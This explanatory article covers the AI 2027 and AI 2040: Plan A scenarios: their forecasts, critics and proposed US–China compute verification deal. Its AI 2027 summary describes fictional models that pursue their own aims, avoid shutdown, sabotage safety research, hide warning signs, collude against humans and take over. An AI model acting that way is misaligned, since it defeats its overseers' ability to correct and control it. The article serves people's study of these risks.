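# AI 2040: Plan A, the successor to AI 2027, and what its authors mean by "the least bad plan"

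## AI 2027 and the ideas both scenarios rely on

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* are long scenarios about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, published *AI 2027* as a forecast on 3 April 2025 and *Plan A* as a recommendation on 9 July 2026. In *Plan A*, which is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* takes much of its vocabulary, and many of the dangers it is meant to avert, from *AI 2027*.

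Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project. He worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In August 2021 he had written a scenario for the next few years of AI, in which he foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, AI 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a top competitive record; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who volunteered to make their drafts more engaging.

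Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) by starting at the present day, asking what would happen next, writing that period, and asking again until they reached an ending. They scrapped the result and started over many times. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A story this specific is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to come true, but said that working out a future in detail is valuable even when that future is improbable. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the title's year, 2027, the single most likely one, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's had slipped to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's for the automation of coding was 2030, which led some readers to call the title odd.

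### From coding agents to a misaligned system

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world to get more compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI and the computing work done on them. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. The new data centres can train a model with 10²⁸. OpenBrain uses this compute to build models that are good at AI research, because it believes that automating its own research will let it outpace both China and its American competitors.

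By early 2026 the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5. The multiplier covers only better training methods, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional compute, which arrives no faster than before, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

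In AI 2027, China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute. In mid-2026 its leader starts merging the country's AI companies into one national effort, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The theft shrinks OpenBrain's lead to a few months. Its main effect is on later decisions, because anyone in Washington or at the company who wants to slow down must then explain why China would not overtake OpenBrain.

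In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 working as researchers help produce Agent-3, which relies on two technical advances. The first is what AI 2027 calls "neuralese". Earlier models reason in text that people can read, whereas Agent-3 passes long vectors of numbers back into itself. These vectors could carry over a thousand times more information than text, but humans cannot easily interpret them. The second is a training loop in which engineers let a model use a lot of compute on each problem, keep the best answers, train a successor to reach them with less compute, and repeat. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at once, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because more coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become the bottleneck.

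From this point, AI does most of the research that produces better AI, and each gain speeds up the next. This process is called the intelligence explosion, and the period it occupies is called takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, takeoff runs from the automation of coding in March to superintelligence in December. The milestone dates below come from the scenario's race ending, and the multipliers come from the project's summary.

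| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 |
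| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The authors thought this stretch could plausibly go about five times faster or slower.

In AI 2027, nobody at OpenBrain can write goals into a model directly. The company writes a document of rules and principles, trains the model to follow it, and watches how the model behaves. Alignment, which means matching an AI's aims and behaviour to what people intend, therefore depends on what the training actually rewards, and that is mainly success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-3 is flattering and unreliable as a result, though it does not plot against OpenBrain. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027 and does AI research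 better than any human, develops its own aims, which are to continue the research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It completes most of its assigned work but holds back on the small fraction of safety research that might expose it.

Much of the scenario's pessimism depends on this step, and the authors are fairly unsure of it. They write that there is no consensus in the literature about what goals early human-level AIs would have. They also grant that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly faithful English, in which case people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

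OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but none of it is conclusive. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves its results on some alignment tasks, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, though the probes are prone to false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with the leading Chinese company two months behind.

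### The two endings

In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company applies a few quick fixes, and these make the warning signs disappear without touching the cause. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November the Chinese leader, who fears both American power and his own country's AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause treaty. The American president refuses because his side is winning. (*Plan A* imagines the opposite answer.)

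Agent-5 then gains authority mostly by being useful. The AI Futures Project deliberately avoided assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. In the scenario, Agent-5 is just a very competent lobbyist, and the officials it lobbies already want to believe it is safe. During 2028 both countries turn over factories and weapons programmes to their AIs, which secretly agree to support each other against the humans. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. Once there are enough robots to replace human labour, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. This is an example of misaligned takeover, in which AIs with aims nobody intended gain irreversible control over humanity, whether or not humanity goes extinct.

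In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The government pools the leading American projects' compute, outside researchers join the alignment work, and the company returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, so that they can catch misalignment as it emerges. The effort produces a superintelligence aligned to a small group of company executives and senior officials, who now hold power over humanity's future. The AI Futures Project has them use this power largely for the world's good. They release the AI to the public, rapid growth follows, and the American AI buys off China's misaligned one with resources in deep space.

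To keep readers from taking the happier slowdown ending as advice, AI 2027 includes a notice where the two endings split, which says "we do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, with Agent-4 already built and its makers already afraid of China, so the slowdown ending describes a rescue attempted very late. They did endorse choosing the slowdown over the race, and they promised policy recommendations in later work that would be "quite different from what is depicted here". They had reason to want a different plan, since even the good ending depends on alignment research succeeding quickly and then on a handful of people behaving well with no remaining check on them.

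### Reception and record

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, recommended AI 2027, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Critics of AI 2027 concentrated on the forecasting model behind its dates. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the story, relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks an AI's time horizon: how long people take to do the hardest tasks the AI can complete. The horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and about every four months since. The forecasters extended that trend to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, and they gave weight to a version in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Critics pointed out that an ordinary exponential would give dates years later. Some added that the model merely formalised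 what its builders already believed, so someone who already doubted a near-term intelligence explosion had no reason to change their mind. The authors replied that they had put probability on both curves, and that they had formed their views before METR published its graph. The second half of that reply rather concedes the larger criticism, because if the graph did not shape the authors' views, the curve through it illustrates those views more than it supports them.

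The story itself is easier to test because it contains dated predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised that average. The project estimated that uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to people developing software and AI, was only 17 per cent of the prediction. It said it had set its starting estimate for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a study suggesting that AI tools slowed programmers down.

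By August the estimate had risen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. They thought the early-2026 chapter on coding and the predicted Chinese lag of about six months had both been nearly right. They considered the chapter "China Wakes Up" less accurate, since China did not appear to have merged its AI companies. Public attention to AI had not grown as predicted either, at least in the survey they had chosen to measure it. The scenario's assumption of one dominant American company has also become less plausible. Several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reran the story with two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.

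The authors' forecasts have moved later and then earlier. They now usually forecast the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI, which is a somewhat weaker standard than the story's superhuman coder. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the original model had. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 his median was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for his colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

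The simplest of the August methods shows where such spreads come from. It takes the coding speed-up from AI, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2×, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20×. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. But nobody knows the present speed-up precisely. A METR study found between 1.04× and 1.2×, probably an underestimate, while staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4×. The same calculation gives about 44 months from a starting speed-up of 1.04× and about 13 from 4×.

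Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large acceleration below 4 per cent. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, meaning AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

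This revision is large, yet it rests mainly on one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and his co-authors said they had published in haste and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months, while many others remained sceptical. Lifland and his co-authors called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement like the one they had described in *Plan A* that July.

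## From a forecast to a recommendation

The AI Futures Project wants governments to make that agreement but does not expect them to. In 2025 it told readers that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the scenario aimed to predict accurately. *AI 2040* is described on its front page as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that governments carry out Plan A, but the effects it describes after they do so are predictions.

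Much of *Plan A* is still a forecast, but a conditional one, of roughly how the world would go if the United States and China made this deal. If no government adopts the plan, nobody will find out whether that forecast was right. Only the chapters before the deal can be graded the way the project graded *AI 2027*. Hamamoto (2026) summarises those chapters in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. By 2028, AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the authors were not confident about this part either, though even slowing trends gave them some very large numbers.

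The authors also treat the American government differently from every other government. They wrote America to follow their recommendations, a choice Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as deliberately a bit optimistic. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes America as wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to. *Plan A* therefore contains recommendations, predictions, assumptions made for the story, and behaviour meant to be realistic, often combining several of these in a single event.

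### Three events in the scenario

In 2029 the American president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes international cooperation, and China accepts. AI 2040 assumes the proposal, which is also what its authors most want to bring about, but China's answer has to follow from China's own interests. Alexander argues that Chinese leaders would share American worries about the speed of change, social disruption and the risk of extinction. They would also have another reason to sign, because China is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. In the story they also fear what the United States might do to China if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander says the project spent more time on this question than on most of the scenario and concluded that acceptance was plausible, which is a weaker claim than predicting it.

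For the American half of the event, *AI 2040* has to assume that the government will choose this particular plan, not just that it will use good judgement. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that by 2028 the politicians in the story have come to see AI policy as inseparable from competition with China. The reader thought that most politicians regard these as unrelated issues, and that a candidate whose voters dislike AI companies might promise to take the companies over. A wise government could conceivably do that too.

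Realism is also a demanding standard for countries with smaller roles. In *Plan A*, China builds data centres in Canada, where the United States could seize them if the deal collapsed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Mowshowitz, quotes one reader, Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters allowing this, however good the economics were. Mowshowitz did not think this was an especially hard part of the problem, provided that the economics worked out. If Corbitt is right, *Plan A* assumes some convenient behaviour from Canada, although the authors meant to make such assumptions only about the United States.

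The citizen's dividend is harder to classify. The government pays it to every American adult from fees for permits to run compute and robots. Paying it is part of what the wise government does, but its size is a prediction from the project's own economic model. Hamamoto, who reread the text in early October, gives $45,000 a person in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. Alexander's figures at launch were $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The authors say they are uncertain about the numbers and confident only of the broad picture, in which AI transforms the economy and lets governments build up enormous public funds.

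People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 and then $9,000 in the years Hamamoto gives, about a fortieth of the American payment at first and less than a hundredth by 2035. The authors do not consider this fair and call it "a concession to political reality". But they had already set American political reality aside to get the deal, and the story gives no rule for when domestic politics limits what America does. Alexander partly explains where the political will comes from after the deal by saying that voters and politicians start relying on AI forecasting tools that show where each policy leads. This does not explain the decision in 2029, which comes before most of that.

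AI 2040: Plan A recommends waiting until there is high confidence in safety before moving on to superintelligence. The year in the title is a guess about how long that would take, though Axios reported it as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the story, AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and governments pause development there. Researchers spend the following years working on alignment with the AIs' help, and in 2040 regulators begin to allow progress towards superintelligence again.

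Alexander, speaking for himself and not the project, treats the date even more loosely. He thinks a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because treaties break down, a cheater with hidden chips has time to catch up, and better hardware makes cheating easier. In the story, people trust AIs enough around 2040 to give them the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, and most of the danger in waiting goes away. The intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards "just for narrative flow", he writes. He would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure of superintelligence.

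### Why the authors wrote a story

A policy paper would have spared readers much of this sorting, but the AI Futures Project wrote a story because it considers writing one a test of the policy. It calls this method scenario scrutiny. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay the project wrote while it was still drafting *Plan A*, explains how it works. Someone with a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone is already doing what best serves their interests. If the story works only because somebody ignores their incentives for no apparent reason, the policy has a hidden weakness.

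One of the essay's examples is the aim of beating China to human-level AI. If America succeeded and had a year's lead, it could sabotage the Chinese programme, license its own AI to China, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up, and the aim of winning the race doesn't specify which it should do. Another example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. The essay applies it to the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must either continue with a possibly misaligned Agent-4 or give up its lead. The law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it doesn't resolve that choice. Retraining programmes are also inadequate, because an AI that can do people's current jobs may soon be able to do the jobs they retrain for.

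The method also changed *Plan A*. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They say this changed their own current policy priorities, which is better evidence for the method than any of the examples about other people's proposals.

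Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The essay compares it to asking construction firms for a blueprint and a cost breakdown, which helps a client reject bad bids but does not oblige anyone to hire a firm that supplies them. A more basic doubt is whether *Plan A* tests its hardest part at all. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a stress test cannot stipulate the political change on which the policy depends. He has a point by the essay's own standard, since America's change of course is the kind of step that writers are supposed to explain.

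The stipulation is reasonable for exploring what would happen if a government tried the plan, but it is not evidence that any government would. Kokotajlo's answer, in a remark to Axios that Mowshowitz quotes, is that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good when the audience probably won't listen. The stipulation also seems to have hidden a practical problem. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regretted writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thought that serious regulation at home was easier to get than the deal and would make the deal more likely.

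The test of realistic behaviour has a separate problem, because it assumes that governments pursue their interests. One commenter on the essay cited American tariffs and incoherent export controls as evidence that they often do not. The authors had already accepted in a footnote that governments may act out of ignorance or fail to coordinate, but they say that a scenario should then explain why.

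### Six authors and one calendar

According to the essay, perhaps the biggest risk of the method is anchoring on a single story. To reduce this risk, the project writes several stories that start from different conditions, which is the main reason the default date moved. In *AI 2027*, companies automate AI research in 2027. In *Plan A*, they would have done so in 2030 and reached superintelligence the same year if governments had not intervened. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the authors are uncertain about timing and had already written the 2027 version.

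The three extra years come mostly from a change of lead author and are not a retraction. According to Hamamoto's summary of notes on the project's site, when the writing of *AI 2027* began, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that things would go as fast as a 2027 date implied, or faster. Thomas Larsen gave the same odds for 2030 when he started *Plan A*.

Larsen had the final say on the content of *Plan A*, although press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas and wrote a large share of the main scenario. Romeo Dean led the research on verification and the modelling of compute and the economy, and Brendan Halstead led the modelling of secret AI projects. Eli Lifland managed the work and wrote several of the supplements. Ryan Greenblatt, the sixth author, is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and came second among 413 entrants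 in a 2025 AI forecasting contest.

Alexander is not listed as an author this time, though the text includes some of his writing. He says he contributed a bit less than he did to *AI 2027*, and that leaving his name off let him discuss the plan more freely, with less risk of embarrassing the project.

The six do not share one forecast, and Kokotajlo expects faster progress than the scenario shows. He told Lawfare that 2030 was "a bit of a long timeline scenario" from his point of view. In July, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised his interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* and gave his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. He expects it that soon partly because he thinks the process has already started, citing the huge amount of code that AIs write at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who accepts his August estimates of the coding speed-up will think 2030 is late.

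The deal in *Plan A* looks even later since the project's November update. The forecasters now expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027, and if it does, the president would propose the deal about two years too late. The recommendation can still apply if the date changes. On the front page, the AI Futures Project asks for something like the plan soon because the authors do not know how much time remains. But the preparations are harder to move forward, since Alexander wrote in July that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. That fits comfortably before 2029 but might not fit before the end of 2027.

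### What readers can take from it

The best-known criticism of the format is "Selective Optimism" by the researcher Richard Ngo. The project paid Ngo as a part-time consultant to critique its drafts, and the authors asked him to publish his remaining disagreements alongside the launch. He calls *Plan A* an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. He argues that readers of such a document cannot tell whether the authors included an event because they want it, because they have no view on it, or because they dislike it but think it realistic.

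Ngo's main example is the ending. In the 2038 chapter alignment is now a science, in 2039 people begin to trust AIs, and in 2040 they hand over control. He finds this far too abrupt, since most people would have no time to understand the change or consent to it. The authors may prefer something slower and think it unattainable, but he can't tell from the story. He also sees a political risk. An optimistic forecaster has to choose how optimistic to be, and if well-known safety advocates present very fast progress as the good outcome, people may come to see slower outcomes as impossible. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal.

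According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. This answers Ngo for anyone who reads the supplement, but most people who hear about *Plan A* will know little beyond its title, which contains the date. Mowshowitz defends the dates because a story has to follow one path, and critics would have mocked a scenario without them. He adds that the authors would prefer a slower handover. If so, Ngo was right about the central example, because the handover in the recommended scenario is faster than they would like.

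Ngo also objected to the scenario's emphasis on a race with China. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious of their own accord. According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so the authors had to acknowledge it. That reply defends the race as a description of present attitudes, but it does not address Ngo's worry that describing the two countries as racing makes them more likely to race.

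The AI Futures Project had foreseen much of this. In its essay, it said one drawback of scenarios is that they do not show which parts the writers are sure of or which details the argument depends on, and it recommended footnotes and supplements to partly address this. It also warned that busy policymakers need a short list of ideas. *Plan A* is 90 pages long as a PDF, and the project published a one-page policy summary in September, two months after the launch.

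Alexander suggests using Plan A as a floor for other proposals, which he says is how Kokotajlo described it to him. When a politician proposes banning data centres, weakening safety rules to compete with China, or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal eventually leads and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A. The question is useful, but the comparison is fair only if it assumes the same government for both proposals. Plan A assumes a president who makes the right decisions, and a bill to restrict data centres would also look better with that president in charge.

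More scenarios would help with this. The day after the launch, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and called for competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. Even then, the floor would suit only proposals that cover the whole transition to superintelligence. The essay on scenario scrutiny accepts that a narrower measure can be worthwhile without changing how the scenario ends. It suggests testing such a measure by imagining a future in which it would matter, then asking how likely that future is.

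## What Plan A asks governments to do

The plan starts in 2029, when the American president offers China joint regulation of AI. In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, a series of shocks from new AI models has by then convinced the US government that it has no control while the race continues, but its analysts warn that if America slowed down alone, China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. China accepts the offer, but neither government trusts the other, so the authors tried to design a deal that each would want to keep even if it expected the other to cheat as hard as it could.

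Both governments declare how many AI chips they hold and where. They also stop training new models but keep running existing ones, which is called inference. Allowing inference spares the businesses that already depend on AI, but it makes the pause harder to check because the same chips can do both training and inference. The tools for telling the two apart were not ready in December, when David (in Somerville) (2026) reviewed them in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He thought a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

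Plan A therefore depends on somebody building these tools before the president needs them. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo asked engineers to start now on kits that would restrict an existing data centre to inference. Money is not much of an obstacle, since the first round of verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and such hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

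By 2030 the monitoring is in place and research resumes. The countries that have joined the deal form the Consortium. Each member regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, and there is no global regulator. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, up to a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Other countries accept the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander considers their membership a nice gesture more than a necessity, since they could do little with AI by themselves. This is less true of Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the chips.

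Plan A is much less definite about how the Consortium decides what to forbid. In one dispute in the scenario, the test is whether a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers a training practice unsafe. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan only half a deal for this reason. Agreements usually limit what the parties can dispute, as the World Trade Organization does with its procedure for settling disputes. Two governments about to make their economies vulnerable to each other would want to know the procedure for settling disputes before they signed.

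One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design, but thought the deal would be a big improvement even if governments had to work things out case by case. Kokotajlo's model for the deal is the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Such contact suits a deal whose rules must keep changing as AI does. But the wartime allies had a common enemy and fell out soon after defeating it, whereas the Consortium has to last at least a decade.

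The pause begins in 2035, at the level of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. During it, companies keep the AIs in closely guarded data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them, and use them to work on alignment. Alexander describes about ten years of this work, although the scenario's calendar leaves only about five. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

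Around 2040, governments gradually give AI the final say on matters such as nuclear launches, which Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. The American president and the Chinese leader still decide day-to-day policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for somebody attempting a coup. The handover does not automatically start the move to superintelligence, because a method that can align human-level AIs may not work on far more capable ones.

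### How the four principles fit together

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles. The first is to buy time by ruling out intelligence explosions, so that AI improves every year at a more ordinary pace. The second is total research transparency, under which companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely, so that no company or government has models far beyond what the public understands and can use. The last is to keep progress reversible in case the deal collapses.

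Broad diffusion mostly follows from buying time and publishing the research. A company a year behind can read how the leaders trained their models, and the leaders cannot use automated research to pull away while it catches up. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier this way. Kokotajlo also wants the public to get useful AI earlier. He thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the opposite.

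Transparency also helps enforce the slower pace. If a company starts automating its research in a way the rules forbid, outsiders can see it. And a company that must publish its discoveries gains less from racing to make them.

Plan A includes reversibility because the world would keep building data centres during a slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go faster than before. To prevent this, Plan A would have governments destroy the data centres built since the deal, under an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

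For similar reasons, the Consortium tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Regulators can count chips, limit them and, as a last resort, destroy them, but they can't do any of this to an algorithm that people already know.

### Finding the chips

The deal works only if governments can find nearly all the chips. Frontier AI needs ever more of them, which is one reason the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared data centres are being used as their owners claim and that nobody is running undeclared ones.

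New chips are fairly easy to control because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few can manufacture them. The designers include Nvidia and Huawei, and the manufacturers include TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC. Under Plan A, the two governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check that they comply.

Most existing chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Satellites can see these buildings, which is partly why Algorism, in an otherwise critical essay, praises Plan A for not assuming good faith. Kokotajlo estimates that large sites like these, which countries could declare, hold about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI. Investigators would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

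The two countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other side's auditors can visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, mechanisms on the chips could prove their location remotely.

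Published figures for the share of chips this search would miss differ slightly. In the main text of Plan A, about 1 per cent stay hidden. Alexander, citing the scenario's supplement on covert projects, says that governments could trace 98.5 per cent, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. The scenario's world stock at the start of 2029 is about 200 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, according to a reply to a reader in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post. The main text's figure would leave about 2 million of these unaccounted for, and Alexander's about 3 million.

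No single cheater would have all of these chips. The scenario's covert Chinese project has about 500,000. If that is 1.5 per cent of China's chips, China has about 33 million, or a sixth of the world's stock. In *AI 2027*, China had only 12 per cent of the world's compute. That share would be 24 million chips, and at the same 1.5 per cent China could hide 360,000 of them. So the scenario, if anything, gives the cheater a bit more than Alexander's percentage would suggest.

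Even so, AI research elsewhere uses around 100 million H100-equivalents, two hundred times as many as the covert project has. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

One reader couldn't see why a covert project would need over ten years to finish one year's work, since the pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived and nearly all the research is public. The reply was that compute drives much of the progress and the project has very little of it. According to the same reply, the project would benefit from any algorithms that leaked to it, which is one of the main reasons for the Consortium to rely on compute. The estimate of a decade therefore assumes that the Consortium restrains algorithmic progress as well as finding the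 chips.

Chip smuggling offers independent evidence of how well tracing might work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total compute and more than the scenario's covert project has. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, and examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer.

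Many smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary data centres in China, whose owners could declare them under a deal. But an investigator using the manufacturer's records might trace them only to the first buyer. If China had between 24 and 33 million H100-equivalents in 2029, chips smuggled up to 2025 would make up 2 to 3 per cent of them on the median estimate, which is more than the 1.5 per cent Alexander allows for missing chips. So sales records alone can't account for 98.5 per cent of the chips. Inspectors would have to find the data centres, or China would have to declare them honestly.

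Alexander calls such a system "trustless". Friedman objects that each government would still have to trust the other's opening declaration, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for weighing evidence, and trust that the other side was not using inspections to spy. He is right about the word, and the opening declaration is probably the weakest point, since later counts start from it. But Plan A's argument still holds if some of that trust is misplaced, because a government that lied about a few thousand chips would have broken the deal but still be far from winning.

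### Growth under a limit

AI 2040: Plan A projects unprecedented economic growth even though the Consortium is holding AI back. As of Kokotajlo's interview in late July 2026, the scenario had GDP growing by about 85 per cent in 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans still had jobs by 2036–37. A footnote in the launch version, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, had world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 per cent a year. (The footnote said "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader flagged as a mistake.) Many people doubt these numbers.

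Growth would be faster still, but member countries agree that no economy may more than double in a year. They enforce this by capping compute with tradable permits. The limit is for security. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, then after ten years America's economy would have grown nine times as much as China's, and America could easily crush China. If China expected this, it would have little reason to stay in the deal.

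The Consortium also restricts AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all members monitor. Otherwise somebody could use the technology that cures cancer to make a biological weapon. The zones also keep enormous automated factories away from people's homes.

At launch, Alexander said the government would peg the citizen's dividend to compute because most other goods would become so cheap that ordinary prices would be a poor guide. The dollar amounts are therefore hard to compare with present incomes. Revisions to the site since July also make it harder to compare the amounts with each other.

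### Cotra's case for open research

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls transparency the "beating heart" of Plan A. Roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever a company's own researchers see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment they can. Customers' data and the model weights would stay secret, and even the researchers would have no direct access to the weights.

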